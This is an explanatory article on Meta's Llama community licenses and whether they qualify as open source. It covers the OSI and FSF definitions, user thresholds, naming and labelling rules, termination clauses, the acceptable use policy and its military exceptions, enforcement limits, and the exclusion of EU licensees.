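# Meta's Llama licenses and the dispute over calling Llama open source

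## What an open source license is, and how Llama came to have its own

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta has released since February 2023. Developers can download the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and run the models on their own machines. Most developers pay nothing, but they must accept the Llama Community License, which Meta wrote itself and has issued in a separate version for each release from Llama 2 on. Meta has called the models open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US nonprofit that maintains the Open Source Definition and approves licenses under it, disagrees, as does the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for the older idea of "free software".

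### What a license does

Copyright gives the author of a program control over who may copy it, change it and pass it on. A license is the author's permission to do those things, nearly always with conditions. An open source license permits almost everything with few conditions, whereas an ordinary commercial license permits little beyond running the program.

Whether Llama is open source does not depend on the fact that most people pay nothing for it. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* explains that "free" refers to liberty, so a person may pay for a copy of a free program, and getting a program for nothing does not make it free. The Free Software Foundation sponsors the GNU Project and uses its definition.

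Most free software licenses are based on copyright, which limits what an author can demand. Some are based on contract instead, and the GNU Project warns that a contract can impose a much larger range of restrictions. The Llama licenses are written as contracts. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), a person accepts the terms by clicking "I Accept", or by using or distributing any part of the models.

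This may matter more for models than for programs, because weights come from a training run rather than a human author, and it is unclear whether copyright covers them. The Open Source Initiative, in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, takes no position and expects the legal system to settle the question over time. If courts decide that copyright does not cover weights, Meta would have to rely more on the agreement, which is presumably harder to enforce against somebody who never accepted it.

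### What a model release consists of

A programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into a file the computer can run. Anyone with the source can change a line and build the program again. Language model developers instead collect training data, mostly text, and write training code that runs the data through the model and adjusts its weights until it predicts text well. Using the finished model requires the weights and inference code, which loads them and produces output. A full release would therefore include the weights, inference code, training code and training data. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* describes a consensus on much the same list.

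With a model's weights and inference code, a developer can run the model or train it further on new examples to make a derivative model. From these alone, the developer can't rebuild the model from scratch or find out what its makers trained it on. A model is usually called "open weights" if people can download its weights, whatever the license allows.

When Meta (2023) announced Llama 2, it offered the weights and what it called starting code. The license agreement's longer list includes code for running the model, training it and fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular use), but not the training data.

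### The standards in the dispute

OSI's Open Source Definition (OSD) has ten criteria, which OSI derived from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-built operating system. The fifth and sixth matter most for Llama. The fifth prohibits a license from discriminating "against any person or group of persons". The sixth prohibits field-of-use restrictions, which are terms that keep anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor". OSI's examples are bans on business use and genetic research.

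*The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains the Open Source Initiative's reasons for points 5 and 6. Under point 5, no license may lock anybody out, because OSI wants the widest possible range of people to be able to contribute. Point 6 is mainly meant to stop "license traps" that keep businesses from using open source commercially. Neither point makes an exception for well-intended restrictions or for those that affect only a few companies. A license may not even adopt export rules as its own conditions, though it may warn users that those rules exist.

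The Free Software Foundation sets nearly the same requirements through four freedoms, numbered from zero. Freedom 0 is the freedom to run the program "as you wish, for any purpose". The other three cover studying and changing the program, passing on copies, and passing on changed versions. The GNU Project explains that freedom 0 lets any person or organization use the program for any kind of job, whatever the developer's purpose, without having to communicate with the developer about it. Denying a freedom to some users makes the program nonfree, so freedom 0 includes what OSD points 5 and 6 require together.

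Nobody wrote either text with weights in mind. Point 2 of the OSD requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, and when OSI took up the question in 2022 there was no agreed answer to what that form is for a model. Its answer is the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which came out in October 2024. In version 1.0 the Open Source Initiative carries the older freedoms over: anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and may study it, modify it and share it. The new element is a list of what the developer has to hand over:

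- **Parameters.** The weights and other configuration settings, under terms OSI has approved.
- **Code.** The complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under an OSI-approved license.
- **Data information.** An account of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

OSI applies the same list of requirements to a whole system, a model or a set of weights alone, so a developer cannot avoid them by describing a release as "only weights".

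Data information is the contested item. The definition does not require developers to release the training data itself (BigDATAwire, 2024), but they must describe all of it and say where others can get whatever is public or for sale. In its answers to questions, OSI goes somewhat further than the definition's text and writes that developers must share any data they can legally reshare. For the rest, OSI argues that the law often lets developers train on data, such as medical records, without letting them pass it on. Some critics reply that without all the data nobody can fully reproduce or inspect a system. OSI answers that requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data.

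OSI's process for reaching this position is also open to some criticism. Volunteers split into four groups, each studying one system, and voted on which components people need to use, study, modify and share it. Two Meta employees were in the Llama 2 group. The volunteers rated training code as required but training datasets as only "maybe required". By its own account, the Open Source Initiative then tested a working hypothesis that a definition that didn't require the datasets would include Pythia, a research model from the nonprofit EleutherAI, but exclude Llama and certain others. A skeptic could say OSI fitted the definition to the results it wanted. The part of OSAID about permissions is easier to defend because it restates principles that OSI and the Free Software Foundation had applied to software for decades.

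### Two separate questions

Calling a model open source therefore involves two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that the license leaves everyone free to use the model for anything. The second is that the developer has released enough for others to study and rebuild the model.

One of Meta's own models has an open source license but lacks some of the components needed to be fully open source. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, which is not a Llama model. *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists its license as Apache 2.0, a standard open source license. Hugging Face called the model "open source!" in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). In *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, Saini (2026) quotes Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry body OpenUK, as saying that the model, unlike Llama, comes on "a true open source licence without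 any commercial restrictions". But Brock did not consider it fully open source, because Meta had released the weights without the training data, code and other components.

OSI's volunteers concluded that BLOOM, a model from the research collaboration BigScience, would probably pass OSAID if BigScience changed its legal terms. Pythia passed, as did OLMo, a model from the research institute AI2. Llama 3.3 falls short on both documentation and licensing in the European Open Source AI Index, a university-backed catalog that rates models on openness. According to its entry, last updated in March 2026, the model has no datasheet (a document describing the training data), its model card leaves out the training process, and OSI does not recognize its license.

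Checking a license is much easier than checking whether a developer has released enough parts of an AI system, because the license is a single document. OSI's volunteers tried to review 13 systems, and most could not finish because they could not find the documentation. OSI says the results are not a certification and that it will continue to review only legal documents, not individual AI systems. So a developer can get an official answer from OSI about a license, but not about whether it has released enough parts.

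The separation also means that people can judge the Llama license against points 5 and 6 without accepting OSAID, whether they think it requires too much information about data or too little.

### A standard license and a company's own

Apache 2.0 is a license that doesn't restrict who can use the work or for what purpose. The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open source projects, approved it in 2004 and invites others to use it for their own work. To apply it, a developer fills in a year and a name on a short notice and attaches the notice to the work. The license text is the same for a database, a phone app or a model.

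Under the Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004), every contributor grants a free, perpetual, worldwide and irrevocable copyright license to copy, change and distribute the work. Most of the conditions apply to people who distribute the work, who must include a copy of the license, mark the files they changed, and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. They may license their own modifications under different terms. Contributors also license their relevant patents, but a user who sues someone over patents in the work loses that patent license. The license includes no warranty and no general right to use the owner's trademarks. It has no clause about the size of the user or what the work is used for.

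A company can put whatever terms it wants in a license for its own product. In the Llama 2 agreement, Meta licenses "Meta's proprietary Llama 2" under a "limited" and "non-transferable" grant, which it may end if the user breaks the terms. The GNU Project accepts termination for a breach, since it requires only that a license be irrevocable for people who have done nothing wrong. The agreement differs from Apache 2.0 mainly in requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate license, and in making a list of forbidden uses part of the contract.

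Homemade licenses also make more work for users. The GNU Project complains that users have to understand each additional license before they can rely on it. A company's lawyers will already have read Apache 2.0, but every Llama release comes with a new version of its license for them to read.

The *Troubleshooting & FAQ* on Meta's developer site includes the question of whether Llama models are open source. Meta does not answer yes or no, but describes the license as "a bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse.

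### From LLaMA to Llama 2

The first model, then spelled LLaMA, also had a custom license, but a much narrower one. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on February 24, offered the model in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, under a noncommercial research license. People had to apply for access, which Meta granted case by case to academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society. Meta said the restrictions were partly meant to prevent misuse.

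The arrangement held for a week. On Friday, March 3, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through torrents, a way of sharing files without a central server. One user filed a request on Meta's own code page to add the torrent link there, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The DeepLearning.AI article *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Meta filed takedown requests against sites that hosted the model. Meta kept its release strategy, however. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that the strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness". Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*, also reported that Meta would not give up open research.

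Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. People with the torrent could run and modify the model, but Meta had not licensed them to do so. A business that cared about its legal position could not build a product on LLaMA.

On July 18, 2023, Meta announced Llama 2 as free for research and commercial use, with Microsoft as its preferred partner, and called it the next generation of "our open source large language model". That wording also described the first LLaMA as open source, although its license had barred all commercial use. It is hard to tell whether the leak pushed Meta toward allowing commercial use. Meta did not mention the leak in the announcement. It cited more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model and argued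 that outside developers would find and fix problems faster.

Meta kept the application step in a lighter form. Meta's *Llama Models* (2024), the guide on its code page, tells people who want the weights from Meta to accept the license, wait for approval and then use an emailed link that expires after 24 hours. The license allows redistribution under the same terms, so they can also get a copy from someone else.

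Meta's guide lists a separate license and use policy for each later release. It gives December 4, 2024 as the launch date for Llama 3.3, but the license text on the page for Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024) gives December 6. The list below follows the license because the release date can have legal effect. In Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), for example, the release date determines the month in which Meta counts a company's users.

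- Llama 3: April 18, 2024
- Llama 3.1: July 23, 2024
- Llama 3.2: September 25, 2024
- Llama 3.3: December 6, 2024
- Llama 4: April 5, 2025

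## Who may use Llama, and what they must do in return

All six versions of the Llama Community License have the same structure. Meta grants broad rights to use and change the model, lists what people must do when they pass it on, requires the largest companies to ask permission, and sets out how everyone else can lose their rights. The Llama 3.2 text is a convenient example because Llama 3.1, 3.3 and 4 have the same main terms on these points.

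### What Meta grants

In section 1.a, Meta gives the licensee the right to use, copy, distribute and modify the "Llama Materials" (the weights, code and documentation) and to make derivative works from them, anywhere in the world and free of charge. The grant doesn't distinguish between research and business, so a startup can sell a product built on Llama without paying Meta. The license is also "non-transferable", so a company can't transfer its rights to another company.

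Licensees own the changes they make. A hospital that trains Llama further on its own records doesn't have to publish the resulting model or give it to Meta, although Meta still owns the original. Developers may also adapt the models for uses Meta didn't build them for. For example, Llama 3.1 and 3.3 officially support eight languages and Llama 4 supports twelve, but developers may fine-tune them for others if they follow the license and the acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that is part of the contract.

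The licensee carries most of the legal risk. Meta offers no warranty, not even that Llama doesn't infringe anyone's rights. If a third party brings a claim against Meta over how a licensee used or distributed Llama, the licensee must indemnify Meta. Apache 2.0 also comes without a warranty, but under it only distributors who offer their own warranty or support must indemnify the original contributors.

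### The user threshold

Section 2 requires a company to request a license from Meta if the products and services "made available by or for Licensee, or Licensee's affiliates" together had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the version came out. Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion", and the company has no rights under the agreement until Meta agrees. The section is titled "Additional Commercial Terms", but the restriction also covers research.

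The user count includes everything the company offers, whether or not it uses Llama. Some third-party pages get this wrong, including ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. In what it presents as Meta's original clause, only products "you have built using the Llama Materials" count. Under that wording, a company with two billion users that had never used Llama would have a count of zero. The clause would apply to almost nobody, since hardly anyone has a product built with a model in the month before its release.

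SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, from the South Korean phone company, makes a milder mistake. It takes a single app, T phone, with 5 million monthly users, and concludes that the company can use Llama freely. Meta's text would have SK Telecom add the users of all its other products and those of its affiliates. The answer is very likely the same for a phone company in a country of about 50 million people, but a large group with dozens of apps could reach the wrong answer this way. (The guide's example of a service over the limit is Facebook, which belongs to Meta.)

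The date matters as much as the number. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, so the month that counts is June, as Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the release. Meta does not count again later. Take a company with 650 million monthly users in June 2023 and 900 million in June 2024:

- **Llama 2 (July 2023).** Meta counts the 650 million users from June 2023. The company can accept the license without asking, and it keeps its rights to Llama 2 however large it becomes.
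- **Llama 3.1 (July 2024).** Meta counts the 900 million users from June 2024. The company must ask, and it can't use Llama 3.1 while it waits for an answer.

Likewise, a company that shrank from 720 million users to 500 million over the same year would still need permission for Llama 2 but could use Llama 3.1 without it.

Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, reported 750 million monthly active users in 2023. If it still had that many in June, it was about 7% over the threshold and needed Meta's permission to use Llama 2.

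Daring Fireball's *Facebook Releases Llama 2 Under an ‘Open for Everyone Other Than Really Large Rivals’ License* (2023) called the 700 million figure "oddly specific". Fortune also described the clause as a move to lock out rivals, which it found unsurprising given Meta's history of fierce competition, and mentioned ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Snap fits this explanation well, since it competes with Meta for users and advertisers. SK Telecom offers a more charitable explanation, that the limit prevents big technology companies from having exclusive use of Llama. This isn't very convincing, because the license is non-exclusive, so no licensee could shut out anyone else.

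In practice, the clause lets Meta decide which of the largest companies can use Llama, and on what terms. Microsoft has far more than 700 million users but was still Meta's preferred partner for Llama 2.

The agreement does not define "monthly active users" or "affiliates". Suppose a company has a messaging app with 400 million users and a game with 350 million, and 100 million people use both. Adding the two figures gives 750 million, which is over the threshold, but counting each person once gives 650 million, which is under it. SK Telecom's guide counts unique users of a product, which is the usual meaning of the term, but the agreement does not specify how to combine users across products. Only a handful of companies are close enough to the threshold for this to matter.

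The threshold has one exemption, in section 1.b.ii, for companies that receive Llama from a licensee "as part of an integrated end user product". For example, a retailer with a billion customers can buy accounting software that contains Llama without asking Meta. Without this exemption, small software makers could not sell Llama-based products to the largest companies. Meta doesn't define an integrated end user product either, but a bare copy of the weights from a download site is surely not one. The exemption lifts only the threshold, so the retailer still has to follow the rest of the agreement.

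### Labels, notices and names

A company that uses Llama only internally has nothing to label. The duties in section 1.b begin when someone distributes Llama or a derivative model, or offers a product or service that contains either of them. Under the Llama 3.2 license, that person must do the following:

- include a copy of the agreement with the model
- keep a text file named "Notice" with Meta's copyright line in every copy
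- prominently display "Built with Llama" on a related website, user interface, blog post, "about" page or product documentation

These duties are light, and the first two resemble what Apache 2.0 requires. The label requirement goes further, because any company that offers a public product built on Llama must say so publicly. It can put the label in the documentation, though, where few customers will look.

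Anyone who uses Llama, "or any outputs or results" from it, to create or improve an AI model and then releases that model must also put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. Because the rule covers outputs, it applies even to models that contain none of Meta's weights. Developers often train one model on text written by another, which is called distillation when a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. If a company built a model called Aurora from scratch but generated 1% of its training text with Llama 3.2, it would have to release the model as "Llama Aurora" or something similar, since the rule has no minimum share. If another developer adopted the same rule for its own model, nobody could release a model trained on outputs from both without breaking one of the two licenses.

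The rule, however, binds only people who have accepted the agreement. Using Llama's outputs does not count as acceptance, because outputs are not part of the Llama Materials. Somebody who trains a model on Llama-written text found on the web, without ever having used Llama, has probably not accepted the agreement.

Meta developed these terms over several licenses. The Llama 2 license had no naming rule or label requirement, but it prohibited using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", except Llama 2 and its derivatives. Read literally, this barred developers from using Llama 2's answers to improve even Llama 3. It did not cover other kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. The Llama 3 license kept the ban and added the label and the naming rule, both with wording specific to Llama 3.

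Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* dropped the ban three months later and extended the naming rule to models trained on Llama's outputs. Developers could now use Llama to improve a competing language model if that model carried Llama's name. Meta kept both terms in its *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* and its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*. It kept the user threshold at 700 million throughout and changed only the month in which it counted users.

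| Version | Month in which Meta counts users | May outputs improve other language models? | A new model's name must begin with | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | June 2023 | No | No rule | None |
| Llama 3 | March 2024 | No | "Llama 3" | "Built with Meta Llama 3" |
| Llama 3.1 | June 2024 | Yes | "Llama" | "Built with Llama" |
| Llama 3.2 | August 2024 | Yes | "Llama" | "Built with Llama" |
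| Llama 3.3 | November 2024 | Yes | "Llama" | "Built with Llama" |
| Llama 4 | March 2025 | Yes | "Llama" | "Built with Llama" |

(Meta's two release dates for Llama 3.3 give the same month.)

Since Llama 3.1, the license has let developers distill Llama into a different language model, which it previously banned, as long as they include "Llama" in the new model's name. That condition may still be unacceptable to a company with its own brand, because under section 5.a any goodwill that comes from using the word "Llama" belongs to Meta.

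In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama in two sizes, made by further training Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 models on answers from its own model, R1. Both Llama licenses require the new model's name to begin with "Llama", but DeepSeek put the word at the end. Unless Meta agreed to the name separately, it breaks the rule. The breach is not very serious, since the name still shows that the model comes from Llama. But if a company as prominent as DeepSeek got the word order wrong, smaller developers probably do too.

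Hosting companies seem better placed to follow the rules on notices, because they have lawyers and a standard page for legal terms. *Applicable model developer licenses and terms*, from the data and AI company Databricks, lists the license, Meta's copyright line and the acceptable use policy for each Llama model the company offers. Databricks also tells customers that they are responsible for complying with these terms. One company's practice is weak evidence of how often others leave the notices out.

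### How a licensee can lose Llama

Meta can end the agreement if the licensee is "in breach of any term or condition". The Llama 3.2 text has no exception for small breaches and does not require Meta to give a warning or time to fix the problem. In principle, Meta could therefore end the agreement over a missing "Built with Llama" label or a name with "Llama" in the wrong place. A court might hesitate to enforce the clause over something so minor, but relying on that would be risky for a company that has built its product on Llama.

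Meta has not reserved a right to end the agreement for any other reason, so it can't withdraw Llama 3.2 from a licensee who follows the terms just because it has changed its strategy. The agreement also has no clause that lets Meta rewrite it later. This helps businesses, because a company content with an old version can keep using it indefinitely.

After termination, the licensee must delete the Llama Materials and stop using them. This makes owning one's changes much less useful, because fine-tuning adjusts Meta's weights and the result usually can't run without them. The hospital from the earlier example would still own its modifications but would have no model to use them with.

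The agreement doesn't mention people who got copies from a licensee that later lost its rights. Each of them accepts the agreement by using the model, so they appear to have their own license from Meta, which would continue.

A licensee can also lose its rights by going to court. Under section 5.c, all of its licenses end if it sues Meta "or any entity" and alleges that Llama or its outputs infringe intellectual property that the licensee owns. There are three differences from an ordinary breach:

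- The licenses end on the day of filing, without any decision by Meta.
- The outcome of the lawsuit makes no difference, so a licensee loses Llama even if it wins.
- The target doesn't have to be Meta. Suing another company over that company's Llama-based product has the same effect.

A newspaper publisher that uses Llama to sort its archive must stop using it at once if it sues for copyright infringement because it believes Llama reproduces its articles. The publisher could sue Meta over an advertising contract and keep its license, because that claim isn't about whether Llama infringes anything. Meta's clause is much broader than the patent clause in Apache 2.0, because it covers every kind of intellectual property, including copyright, and ends the whole license. Most licensees will never be affected, but the clause matters to publishers and other owners of large collections of text, who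 are the most likely to have a claim against an AI developer.

### The Muse Model License

In October 2026 Meta used a different approach for Muse Spark Open, an open-weights version of a model it had kept proprietary since April. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the new Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Riley (2026) reported in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that a company needs a separate agreement with Meta if it offers the model as a paid hosted service and its gross revenue over 12 months has exceeded $20 million, but that developers who adapt the model or ship it inside their own software pay no fee. Riley also reported that products built on the model must show the label "Built with Muse Spark Open" and that the license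 prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses.

A hosted service runs a model on its own machines and charges customers to use it. Such services matter more for Muse Spark Open than for the smaller Llamas because it has 816 billion parameters. Meta demonstrated it on two high-end Apple desktop computers with a combined memory of about a terabyte, which is more than most developers have. Many developers will therefore rent access, and the license gives Meta some control over the companies that sell it. Meta also sells access to its own models, so it presumably has a commercial interest in the terms on which other companies do so.

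The new threshold covers some companies that were exempt under the old one. For example, a hosting company with $30 million in annual revenue and 5,000 business customers has far fewer than 700 million users, so it could offer any version of Llama without asking Meta, but it needs an agreement to offer Muse Spark Open. Meta named seven platforms that offered the model on the first day, including Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten, and it calls five of them its "hosted inference partners". This suggests that Meta already had agreements with at least some of them.

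Some very large companies are better off under the Muse license. Snap had so many users that it needed Meta's permission to use Llama 2, even just inside Snapchat. According to Riley, no term in the Muse license depends on the number of users, so Snap could build Muse Spark Open into its app without a separate agreement, as long as it did not sell the model as a service. A large cloud company that sold access to the model would need Meta's permission under either license.

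The two thresholds also seem to apply at different times. A company that had fewer than 700 million users when a Llama version came out stays exempt for that version however much it grows, whereas a hosting company can apparently start below $20 million, grow past it and then need an agreement for a model it already offers. The hosting rule is harder to plan around, because the company has to negotiate when its customers already depend on the service.

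It may not always be obvious whether a company is selling the model as a hosted service. One that charges developers for each request to Muse Spark Open clearly is, while one that uses the model for a single feature of a photo editor clearly isn't. A paid chatbot that does little more than pass questions to the model falls between the two.

Meta does not use the Muse license for all of its new models. Muse Glimmer is under Apache 2.0, as Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* also reported. A hosting company of any size can therefore sell access to it without asking Meta. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as Muse Spark Open. Meta has kept the commercial terms for the larger model, which hosting companies can charge more for.

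## The acceptable use policy and the exclusion of European licensees

The acceptable use policy applies to everyone who uses Llama, whereas the user threshold affects only a few companies. Section 1.b.iv of the license incorporates the policy, so Meta may end the license over a forbidden use even if the licensee has not read the policy. Model developers also list unsuitable uses in model cards, the documents that describe a model, but *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that those lists are not legally binding.

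Users also promise not to "allow others to use" Llama for anything on the list. A company with a Llama-based chatbot therefore has some responsibility for what its customers do with it, though the policy doesn't specify how closely the company must watch them.

The license gives a web address for the policy instead of reproducing it, and the policy refers readers to the "most recent copy" at that address. Meta could argue that this lets it change the rules for existing users, even though the license has no clause for amendments. It doesn't seem to have done this much, since the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* on its developer site still lacks several restrictions that Meta wrote for later models.

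### What Meta forbids

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids five groups of uses. Many of these uses are crimes almost everywhere, while others are legal. The table gives examples of both, though the division is rough because laws differ between countries.

| Group | Usually illegal anyway | Often legal, but forbidden by Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Violating the law or others' rights | Terrorism, child exploitation, malware, practicing medicine or law without a license | Removing the model's safety measures |
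| Risking death or injury | Illegal drugs and weapons | Military work, nuclear power, running a power grid, work with controlled medicines |
| Deceiving people | Fraud, defamation | Presenting Llama's text as written by a person |
| Hiding dangers | Concealing a serious defect in some products | Failing to tell users about any known danger of an AI system |
| Using harmful outside tools | Using a tool to commit a crime | Connecting Llama to a tool designed for harmful but lawful conduct |

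Where the law already forbids something, the policy mainly gives Meta its own remedy. If a startup sold diagnoses from a Llama chatbot with no doctor involved, Meta could end the startup's license without waiting for a medical regulator to act. A licensed doctor who uses Llama to draft notes does not break the policy's rule against unlicensed medical practice.

The bans on lawful activities affect more ordinary businesses. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company considering Llama to help manage the grid for the city of Burlington, which Meta says the policy prohibits. The company could presumably still use Llama to answer questions about bills, because Meta restricts the operation of critical infrastructure, not the companies that operate it. Meta gives the same answer for businesses that German law registers as critical infrastructure operators.

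Controlled substances are a harder case. The second group starts with activities that risk death or bodily harm, then lists uses "related to" certain subjects, including "regulated/controlled substances". A hospital pharmacy that tracked its morphine with Llama would be using it for something related to a controlled substance, but to keep patients safe. The pharmacy could argue that the policy covers only dangerous uses. However, Meta doesn't ask in the Burlington example whether Llama would make the grid more dangerous, which suggests that it treats everything on the list as forbidden. A cautious hospital would write to Meta, which considers requests for exceptions case by case.

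The rule on disinformation is also unclear. The policy lists disinformation among the ways users may not "intentionally deceive or mislead others", but Meta's FAQ defines it as false or inaccurate information that is intended to mislead people "(or does)", which could include an honest mistake.

The bans on military use, critical infrastructure and controlled substances date back to Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*. The Llama 4 policy also names US laws on biological and chemical weapons and forbids people to "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Neither addition is in Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3.1. The second matters to hobbyists and researchers, who often train open-weights models further so that they refuse fewer requests.

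### Military use in China and the United States

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), published by Reuters on November 1, 2024, reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model. Six researchers from three institutions had described it in a paper that June. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to gather and process intelligence and to answer military questions. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, but did not say whether it had been put into service.

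It isn't clear how good ChatBIT was. The researchers reported that it beat models with roughly 90% of GPT-4's ability. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, reports that the comparison was with Vicuna-13B, a small model based on Llama. The tests included BLEU and ROUGE, which score how closely a model's wording matches a reference text, so a high score is weak evidence of military value.

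Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much. They had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which she called "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (pieces of text) in most models' training data. The comparison isn't very fair, because Meta had already trained the underlying model on a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning needs far less, which is much of the reason people start with somebody else's weights.

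It is also unclear which terms the researchers broke. Pomfret and Pang identify the model as Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. Cheung also links it to Llama 2 but cites Meta's February 2023 paper. If the model was the first LLaMA, the relevant terms were those of the older research license, and anyone who got the model from a leaked copy may never have agreed to them.

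Other Chinese projects fall more clearly under the Llama 2 policy's ban on military use. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned defense company, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. Cheung writes that this raised the score for jamming strategies by about 25% to 31% in their simulation. Researchers at an institute of the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to simulate troops in combat.

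Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". In a statement to Gizmodo, it also called the alleged role of one "outdated" American model irrelevant, because China was investing more than a trillion dollars in technology and Chinese companies were releasing open models of their own. This second argument plays down the harm done by the breach, but if it is right, it also weakens the case for the ban as a way to slow down China's military.

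A few days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to US defense and national security agencies and their contractors. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Scale AI was fine-tuning it for tasks such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries’ vulnerabilities". Meta gave similar access to governments and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*.

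Meta probably didn't do this in response to the Reuters report. Lockheed Martin had built Llama into its own AI system before the announcement, and Meta is unlikely to have arranged 14 partnerships over a weekend.

Clegg argued that America and "the wider democratic world" would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones. He added that countries should act ethically and follow international law when they use AI for national security. RSIS (2025), a school of international affairs in Singapore, mentioned Meta's change of policy among cases in which Western companies appeared to have ignored their ethical principles.

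The exception fits badly with the policy's reasoning. Meta lists military use among activities that risk death or bodily harm, and finding an adversary's weak points carries that risk whichever army does it. A rule that lets democracies use Llama for defense and keeps others out is defensible, but it depends on who the user is, and Meta has not written it into the policy. The Llama 4 policy, published five months after Clegg's announcement, still bans military use with no exception for the United States. A contractor that reads only the public terms would conclude that it can't use Llama for defense work.

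The US government's access to Llama has since broadened. In September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, announced an arrangement covering all federal departments and agencies. GSA (2025) presented it as a way to spare agencies from negotiating separately.

### Enforcement once the weights are public

Meta can enforce the policy only if it finds out about a forbidden use. Meta explains that it can't see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model answers. ChatBIT became known because its makers published a paper, and Meta would probably never have heard of it otherwise. The policy includes an email address for reporting violations, but this only helps when an outsider notices one.

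Meta then has to make the user stop. It can end the license, but it has no technical way to delete anyone's copy. It could also sue, but the license gives California courts exclusive jurisdiction, and a Chinese military institute is unlikely to obey them. Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers" for this reason. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar".

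A company that runs its model on its own servers can enforce its policy much more easily, since it can look at suspicious requests and close accounts, but outsiders know little about how well this works. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforce their policies, and only 2 gave users any justification when they enforced them.

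The two events in November 2024 suggest that the military ban had more effect on American contractors than on the PLA. The Chinese researchers used Llama without permission, but Meta announced permission for Lockheed Martin and others, which would have been pointless if such companies ignored license terms.

The best argument for having the terms is that most organizations that might misuse a model are businesses rather than foreign armies. They have lawyers, insurers and customers, and a lot to lose from openly breaching a contract. The ban on operating critical infrastructure may be one of the more effective ones, because an electric company that wants to put Llama in charge of its grid is easy to identify and can be sued. The same is true of an established marketing firm that wants to write fake reviews. Hosting companies can also cut off customers who break the policy, which Meta can't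 do to someone with a private copy.

The terms also let Meta publicly disown misuse of Llama, as it did with ChatBIT, but this protects only Meta.

But a policy that works mainly on law-abiding users also burdens them. The hospital pharmacy would hesitate to use Llama for its morphine records, while a drug dealer would ignore the policy. The terms are therefore easier to justify when they might stop a respectable company from doing something harmful than when they ban whole subjects. Meta has nevertheless kept such bans in the Muse Model License.

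### The European clause

Llama 4's acceptable use policy excludes some European licensees in a paragraph after the list of forbidden uses. For multimodal models, which handle images or other media as well as text, Meta does not grant the license's main rights to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. Someone who read only the license would conclude that European companies can use the model, because the grant of rights is "worldwide" and Meta names an Irish subsidiary as the licensor for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

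The clause applies to the EU but not to the rest of the EEA. A company based in Norway, which is in the EEA but not the EU, can get a license for Llama 4 from Meta's Irish subsidiary, but a company based in Ireland can't.

The clause also withholds the license itself, whereas the rest of the policy sets terms that a licensee can break, for example by using Llama for spam. An Irish company that downloads Llama 4 has no license, whatever it does with the model.

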